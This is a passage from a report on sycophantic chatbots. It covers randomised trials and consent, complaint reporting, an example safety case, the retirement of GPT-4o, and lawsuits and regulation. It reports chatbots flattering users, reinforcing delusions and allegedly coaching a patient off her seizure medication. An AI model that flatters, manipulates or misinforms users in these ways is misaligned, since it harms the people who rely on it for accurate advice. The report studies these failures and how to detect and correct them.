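The company is in the best position to run such a trial. It can randomly assign users to versions of the real product, keep those versions unchanged, see how much people use them and contact people who stop. Outside researchers can pay volunteers to use a chatbot for a few weeks, as in several experiments described earlier, but they can't normally test an unreleased version or one that remembers a year of someone's conversations. However, the company has a financial interest in the result. Independent researchers could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the questions, publishing the plan in advance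 and analysing the data.

### Facebook's experiment and the problem of consent

A Facebook experiment showed that a trial on this scale can detect tiny effects, but can also go badly wrong. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the experiment, which ran for a week in January 2012 on 689,003 users. Facebook showed some users fewer posts containing positive words and others fewer posts containing negative words. The researchers then counted the emotional words in those users' own posts.

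People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The largest effects were about *d* = 0.02, or roughly one word in a thousand. No user could have noticed such a change, but with around 155,000 people in each group, the experiment had 80% power to detect effects half that size. It measured words rather than feelings, so it doesn't prove that anyone's mood changed. Similarly, a chatbot company that counted opinions in users' messages couldn't be sure that their beliefs had changed, which is a reason to ask people directly what they believe.

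The publication caused an outcry because the users hadn't known they were in an experiment. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's general data policy as informed consent. The journal later published a statement of concern that the work might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

Some defenders of the experiment replied that Facebook changed what people saw all the time, and that critics objected only because somebody had measured the effect and published it. Their reply is a good argument for testing changes before releasing them widely. OpenAI gave the April 2025 update to ChatGPT's users without asking whether they wanted a more flattering chatbot, and a careful trial with a few thousand of them would have exposed far fewer people to it. But the argument doesn't show that a company may try to make people sadder or more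 mistaken without telling them.

A trial of sycophancy can avoid most of the objection. Participants can agree to it in advance, and the company can compare its current version with one it expects to be better, so that nobody gets a chatbot made worse on purpose. If only 1% of invited users agree, the company would need to invite eight million to get 80,000 participants, which is feasible for the largest chatbots.

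Because the trial requires consent, its participants may be more curious or more trusting than other users, and knowing about the trial may make them more guarded. The comparison between versions remains fair because both groups know the same things, but the effect could be larger or smaller among people who declined. The company can describe the purpose in general terms and leave the details until the end, as long as people know what kinds of risk they are accepting.

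### Turning complaints into hypotheses

Trials need hypotheses, and users can supply ones that the company would never have thought of. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permanent system in which people affected by a particular AI product report bad experiences. The organisation running the system would look for patterns across the reports, and would decide in advance what kinds of pattern would lead it to act. Incident databases, by contrast, cover many products, which makes it hard to learn how any one of them behaves.

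A system for detecting these harms could be modelled on the US reporting system for vaccines. A single report that someone fell ill after a vaccination proves little, because people also fall ill for other reasons. Analysts therefore look for conditions that appear unusually often in reports about one vaccine, and then investigate. Soon after Covid-19 vaccines came into use, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, in vaccinated people. Later analysis of the reports helped show that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men.

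The same approach could work for a chatbot. Suppose 40 of every 10,000 complaints about an old version mention advice to stop taking a prescribed medicine, and the figure for a new version is 120. Because these are shares of all complaints, a general rise in complaining wouldn't explain the increase, but a recent newspaper story about medicines could, so the increase is only a reason to investigate. Testers could send both versions several hundred messages from imaginary patients like Nora. If the new version agreed with them more often, researchers could use a classifier to estimate how common such conversations are, and run a trial in which they ask users of each version whether normal readings mean a patient no longer needs her tablets.

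OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models, and found that it made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. A similar set of conversations that people later recognised as flattering would make a good sycophancy test, although it would miss flattery that nobody had noticed.

Dai and colleagues see the reaction to the April 2025 update as an accidental version of their system. Likes and reposts on X combined the complaints and showed that many people had the same problem. The examples were also funny or alarming enough to spread. Around the same time, Reddit users were describing relatives with "spiritual delusions" that developed over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Those stories reached national magazines but led to no comparable action by OpenAI. The problem was harder to fix than a single faulty update, and Dai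 and colleagues suggest that individual stories were also less convincing as evidence of a pattern.

A company that runs a reporting system can compare reports with its records of updates and fix a fault itself, but it can also ignore the results. A regulator or charity has more freedom to publish the results, but usually knows only what people put in their reports. Reports from families, as well as users, would be useful to either. Full transcripts would make reports easier to check but may contain private information about other people, so users and families should be able to remove passages or submit only a description.

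Contented users will still submit very few reports, so part of the remedy is to ask them. A company could contact a random sample of users a month after they asked for advice, show them what the chatbot told them, and ask whether it turned out to be right. By then, some would have seen a doctor, lost money or heard the other side of a quarrel.

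## When does the evidence justify changing or withdrawing a model?

How much evidence a developer needs depends on what it plans to do. It can change a chatbot's standing instructions in hours and reverse the change just as quickly, so a credible warning may be enough. Retiring a model needs a stronger case, because some people will lose something they value. Before judging either step, the developer has to set out what it believes about the chatbot's effects and why, which is the purpose of a safety case.

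### An example safety case

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers maintain each case throughout the system's life. The invented safety case below concerns a new version of a general-purpose chatbot with 100 million adult users. Its main claim is that replacing the current version will not make users' beliefs materially less accurate. The developer counts an average loss of *d* = 0.05 or more as material.

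| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The new version rarely supports users' false beliefs | Sycophancy tests, including long simulated conversations |
| 2. It behaves the same way in real use | Classifier results, with people checking a random sample |
| 3. Users' beliefs do not become materially less accurate | A randomised trial with 40,000 people using each version |
| 4. Vulnerable users do not suffer serious harm that an average would hide | Simulated conversations about delusions, and advice from clinicians |
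| 5. If an earlier step is wrong, the developer will find out and can correct the fault | A complaints system, repeated surveys and a rehearsed rollback |

The first two steps concern the chatbot's behaviour, and the third concerns its effect on people. The developer needs evidence of both, because neither reliably predicts the other. The claim also only compares two versions of the chatbot, so it doesn't establish whether either is better than no chatbot.

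When someone raises a defeater, the developer gathers evidence about it. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the developer can set the defeater aside if the evidence refutes it, but must change the argument or the system if the evidence sustains it.

Some defeaters stay open for a long time. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case with several unresolved defeaters, which it treats as signs of missing evidence rather than proof that the case will fail. More evidence can't settle one of them, which is that continued use of AI agents may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways. Belief drift over several years is a similar problem for the chatbot because a two-month trial can't rule it out, so the developer has to rely on the monitoring in step 5.

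### Three findings that challenge the case

**The chatbot fails a sycophancy test.** In a new test, it agrees with 12% of simulated patients who, like Nora, want to stop a prescribed medicine because they feel well, while the developer's limit is 4%. This undermines step 1, unless the grader counted cases where agreeing was legitimate, such as when the patient's doctor had already told them to stop. If the result holds, the developer should search real conversations for the same fault and recheck what the trial measured. If only one of the trial's 50 questions was about medicines, a serious error on that subject would barely have changed the average score, so a good trial result would be no reason to dismiss the failed test.

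If the trial finds that users of the new version are less accurate by *d* = 0.03, with a margin of error from 0.016 to 0.044, the harm is probably real but below the developer's limit, so step 3 doesn't need to change. The result is a bigger problem for step 1, because beliefs got worse even though the sycophancy tests found nothing wrong. Those tests may have missed one-sided facts or a slant. The developer should also check whether more people dropped out of one group, and how the harm was distributed. An average of 0.03 could mean that everyone became slightly less accurate, or that 3% of people became less accurate by a full standard deviation.

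**A cluster of credible complaints.** Suppose that in one month, 40 families report that a relative has stopped sleeping and believes the chatbot has chosen them for a mission. Several send transcripts in which the new version encourages the belief. These reports challenge step 4, and also step 5 if the developer's monitoring missed the problem. The developer should check that the families reached their conclusions independently, confirm which version their relatives used, and compare how often each version supports such beliefs. The trial is too small to refute the reports. If the new version causes a crisis in one user in 100,000, it would cause 1,000 among 100 million users, but an average of only 0.4 in a trial group of 40,000.

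### Choosing when to act

The developer could use at least four triggers for action: a fixed effect size, an estimate of total harm, serious harm to vulnerable users, or the judgement of experts. The same finding can meet one trigger but not another. Under the second, the developer might act if a change would leave more than 100,000 extra people badly misinformed, meaning more than two standard deviations below the original average for accuracy. If scores follow a normal distribution, a fall of 0.03 standard deviations in the average would add about 167,000 such people among 100 million users.

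| Finding | Effect of at least 0.05? | Over 100,000 more people badly misinformed? | Serious harm to vulnerable users? | Experts object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loss of 0.03 among 100 million users | No | Yes, about 167,000 | No sign of it | Unlikely, as the change is hard to see in a conversation |
| A loss of 0.2 among 50,000 users of a specialist chatbot | Yes | No, about 660 | No sign of it | Possibly |
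| The 40 families' complaints | No detectable effect | No | Yes | Probably, after reading the transcripts |
| OpenAI's April 2025 update, before launch | Nobody measured it | Nobody estimated it | Nobody estimated it | Some testers did |

A fixed effect-size threshold is simple, and a developer can't easily adjust it after seeing the results. But it ignores exposure, so the same flaw counts equally in a product with 100 million users and one with 1,000. An estimate of total harm accounts for exposure but needs assumptions that nobody has tested well. If 90% of the 0.03 loss faded, the number of extra people badly misinformed would fall from 167,000 to about 16,000, and the developer would not have to act.

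A trigger based on harm to vulnerable users protects people whose harm an average would hide, but it would miss a modest loss of accuracy across the whole population. Of the four triggers, only expert judgement can respond to a fault nobody has thought to measure, and OpenAI has promised to let such qualitative concerns block a launch. But experts are less reliable at predicting a chatbot's effect on people, as Conlon and Schwardmann's survey showed.

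These weaknesses favour using several triggers, each leading to a response that suits the strength of the evidence. For example, if the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the new version is causing 20 crises a week, waiting ten weeks for better evidence would mean an expected 0.3 × 20 × 10 = 60 additional crises. That could easily justify a temporary rollback. It would be a weaker reason for permanent retirement, because the downsides of retirement would continue even if the fault turned out not to exist.

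A developer should need less evidence to stop a release than to withdraw a model that people already use. Stopping a release only delays users' access to the new version's improvements, while withdrawing a model takes away something people may have come to depend on.

### Responses from mildest to strongest

The mildest response is to change the model's instructions, as OpenAI did while preparing its April 2025 rollback. In the experiments described earlier, telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but telling models to preserve a writer's position did not reliably help.

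An instruction to agree less can also create new errors. Suppose users make 1,000 claims to a chatbot, of which 800 are true and 200 are false. Before the instruction, the chatbot supports 60 of the false claims and disputes 10 of the true ones. Afterward, it supports 20 false claims and disputes 50 true ones. Its sycophancy has fallen by two-thirds, but its total number of errors is still 70.

Developers can test an instruction on simulated users before trying it on real ones. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested eight models on 16 simulated conversations of 12 turns each, in which a user's delusion gradually develops, and used another model to grade the replies. The eight models offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the turns that needed one. A developer could run the same conversations with and without its new instruction and compare the scores.

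Such a comparison might not predict how the finished product will reply. Researchers usually test models through an API, which lets other software use a model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that models behaved very differently through the API than in the chat interface that the public uses. It also found that conversations with nearly the same average score could develop very differently from turn to turn. An instruction might therefore improve the average without stopping the conversations that escalate.

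Retraining is slower but can change a model's behaviour more deeply. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports that ChatGPT-5, tested in the chat interface, was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced delusions less. This is outside evidence in support of OpenAI's own figures. But the updated models still showed substantial levels of harmful behaviour.

A developer can also limit what a chatbot offers some users. OpenAI estimates which users are under 18, and in August 2026 it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections on subjects such as suicide. The watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of these protections did not work as intended, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*.

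Age is also a poor guide to who is vulnerable. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the ages of the people who died in five cases against OpenAI as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. A perfectly enforced age limit of 18 would have covered only two of them. Limits based on signs of distress could cover adults too, but they would require the company to monitor private conversations and would sometimes restrict people who were well.

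A rollback replaces the whole model, so the developer doesn't need to understand the fault first, but does need an earlier version that is good enough to restore. The version OpenAI restored in April 2025 was also sycophantic. Retirement removes a model for good, which can be difficult, as it was with GPT-4o.

### What happened to GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Paying customers objected so strongly that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some users had told the company they had never had anyone supportive in their lives, a reason for their attachment that Altman found "heartbreaking."

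OpenAI (2026) reports that some subscribers wanted time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The company says their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds.

In January 2026 OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates how many people might have wanted it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes. And 0.1% of 900 million users would still be 900,000 people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold.

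OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o is a weak precedent for withdrawing a model on evidence of harm. In its announcement, the company cited low use and better replacements, not sycophancy or safety. It also kept GPT-4o available through its API, so other companies could still build products with it.

Delay can also cause harm. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a suit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a plan to reduce her seizure medicine to zero over about 25 days and advised her not to tell her doctor. She died on 12 February 2026, the day before OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI had not answered them in court when the report appeared. If they are true, retiring the model earlier might have saved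 her, but a reliable rule against helping people stop prescribed medicines without a doctor might also have done so while keeping GPT-4o available to everyone else.

### The lawsuits and the attorneys general

Wan's case joined a group of lawsuits over GPT-4o. Seven date from November 2025, when two legal organisations accused OpenAI of releasing the model early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). A San Francisco court has since coordinated 12 cases. The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT's "sycophantic design" makes it a defective product, according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a service, and product liability law traditionally applies only to products. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that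 in the case of 16-year-old Adam Raine, the company denied responsibility and blamed his misuse of ChatGPT.

State governments have taken a broader approach. In December 2025, attorneys general from 42 states and territories wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs (Friedman, 2025, *Tech Companies Should Curb 'Sycophantic and Delusional' AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*). According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), they argued that sycophantic outputs may be "dark patterns", meaning designs that manipulate users, and that state laws already require companies to warn people of risks and avoid marketing defective products. The attorneys general also wanted companies to keep monitoring their chatbots after release.

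Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October, accusing the company of breaking consumer protection laws by presenting ChatGPT as safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and dependence. Most of the harms in the complaints are physical or could lead to physical injury, but the states also allege harm to critical thinking, which comes close to a diffuse epistemic harm. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and wants policies that cover the whole industry (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

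### Whether the law can reach a diffuse harm

Product liability law is poorly suited to harms that nobody notices, because it requires an injured person who can show what caused the injury. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* cites *De Leon v. DraftKings*, a gambling case from December 2025 in which a federal court dismissed claims based on addiction because New York law requires a physical injury. Under that rule, Nora could perhaps sue over a stroke, but not over a chatbot gradually changing her politics.

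The distinction between sycophancy and persuasion may also matter in court. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube by separating liability for a platform's design from liability for its content, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. A tendency to agree with whatever users believe looks like a design feature, while a slant towards rent control looks more like the content of speech, which the US Constitution's First Amendment may protect. Companies may therefore be easier to hold liable for sycophancy than for a slant that moves everyone in one direction.

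Consumer protection suits depend less on finding victims, since a state can ask a court to penalise misleading claims about a product. Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land (2026) reports. If a court counted each misled subscriber as one violation, 10,000 subscribers could bring a penalty of $100 million. But the offence is deceiving customers about the product, not changing their other beliefs. A company might satisfy the law with a prominent warning that its chatbot flatters people, although such labels have done little to reduce the flattery's influence.

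Public nuisance, which the states also allege, fits diffuse harm better because it concerns harm to the public as a whole. A state would still have to show that the chatbot had caused this harm. A large randomised trial could provide that evidence, so companies have a legal reason not to run one.

The EU's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones if they materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Regulators can act before any harm occurs, and the harm may be to a group. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

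This ban could cover a chatbot that a company built to flatter lonely people into spending money. It would be much harder to apply to sycophancy that arose by accident in training, because the company could deny that any technique was purposefully manipulative. It is also uncertain whether many tiny harms can amount to a significant harm to a group. And someone whose opinion has shifted may not have behaved differently.

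### Objections to intervening

Many people would call it paternalistic to take away a chatbot that adults have chosen and enjoy. OpenAI endorses the principle of "treating adults like adults", and the people who asked for GPT-4o back knew what they wanted. The objection is strongest when it concerns tone, because a developer has little reason to stop someone choosing a warm chatbot over a cold one, particularly if that person has few people to talk to.

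Users' choice is a weaker reason to keep a model unchanged when the chatbot selects facts to suit them, because most people don't realise this is happening and so haven't chosen it. A developer can make a chatbot warm without making it present one-sided evidence. If someone knowingly asks for only the arguments on one side, perhaps to prepare for a debate, supplying them isn't deceptive.

A harder case is a user who understands that the chatbot is biased and still wants its reassurance. Restricting that person's choice requires a further reason, such as protecting someone else who can't make an informed choice. The restriction will often feel unfair, because a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who has to accept it. Rose, writing about public health, called this the prevention paradox.

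Another objection is that neither companies nor governments should decide which beliefs are false. This is a serious concern when a few companies advise hundreds of millions of people, and a government that could order corrections might use the power against its critics. But a developer can detect much sycophancy without ruling on the truth, by removing the user's opinion from a question and checking whether the facts in the answer change. For example, a model that gives supporters and opponents of rent control different evidence about its effects is faulty, whichever side is right.

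This consistency test won't catch a chatbot that gives everyone the same slanted answer. For disputed political questions, the developer could instead ask people on each side whether the chatbot describes their case fairly. But medical advice sometimes requires the developer to decide what is true. Nora, for example, needs to hear that normal readings don't show she can stop her tablets. The developer can't avoid that decision by leaving the model alone, because its training already affects which answer she gets.

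Withdrawing a helpful model can also leave people worse off. If the old version improves accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chatbot, and the new version scores 0.03 below the old one, then replacing the new version with the old one would gain 0.03, while removing both would lose 0.09. The 0.12 comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment and might not apply to other subjects, but the comparison matters whatever the figures are.

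A trial that compares two versions of a model can justify returning to the better one, but it can't by itself justify leaving users without a chatbot. Before withdrawing a model, the developer also has to consider where users would go instead. Some might ask a doctor or a friend, and others might move to a more sycophantic competitor.
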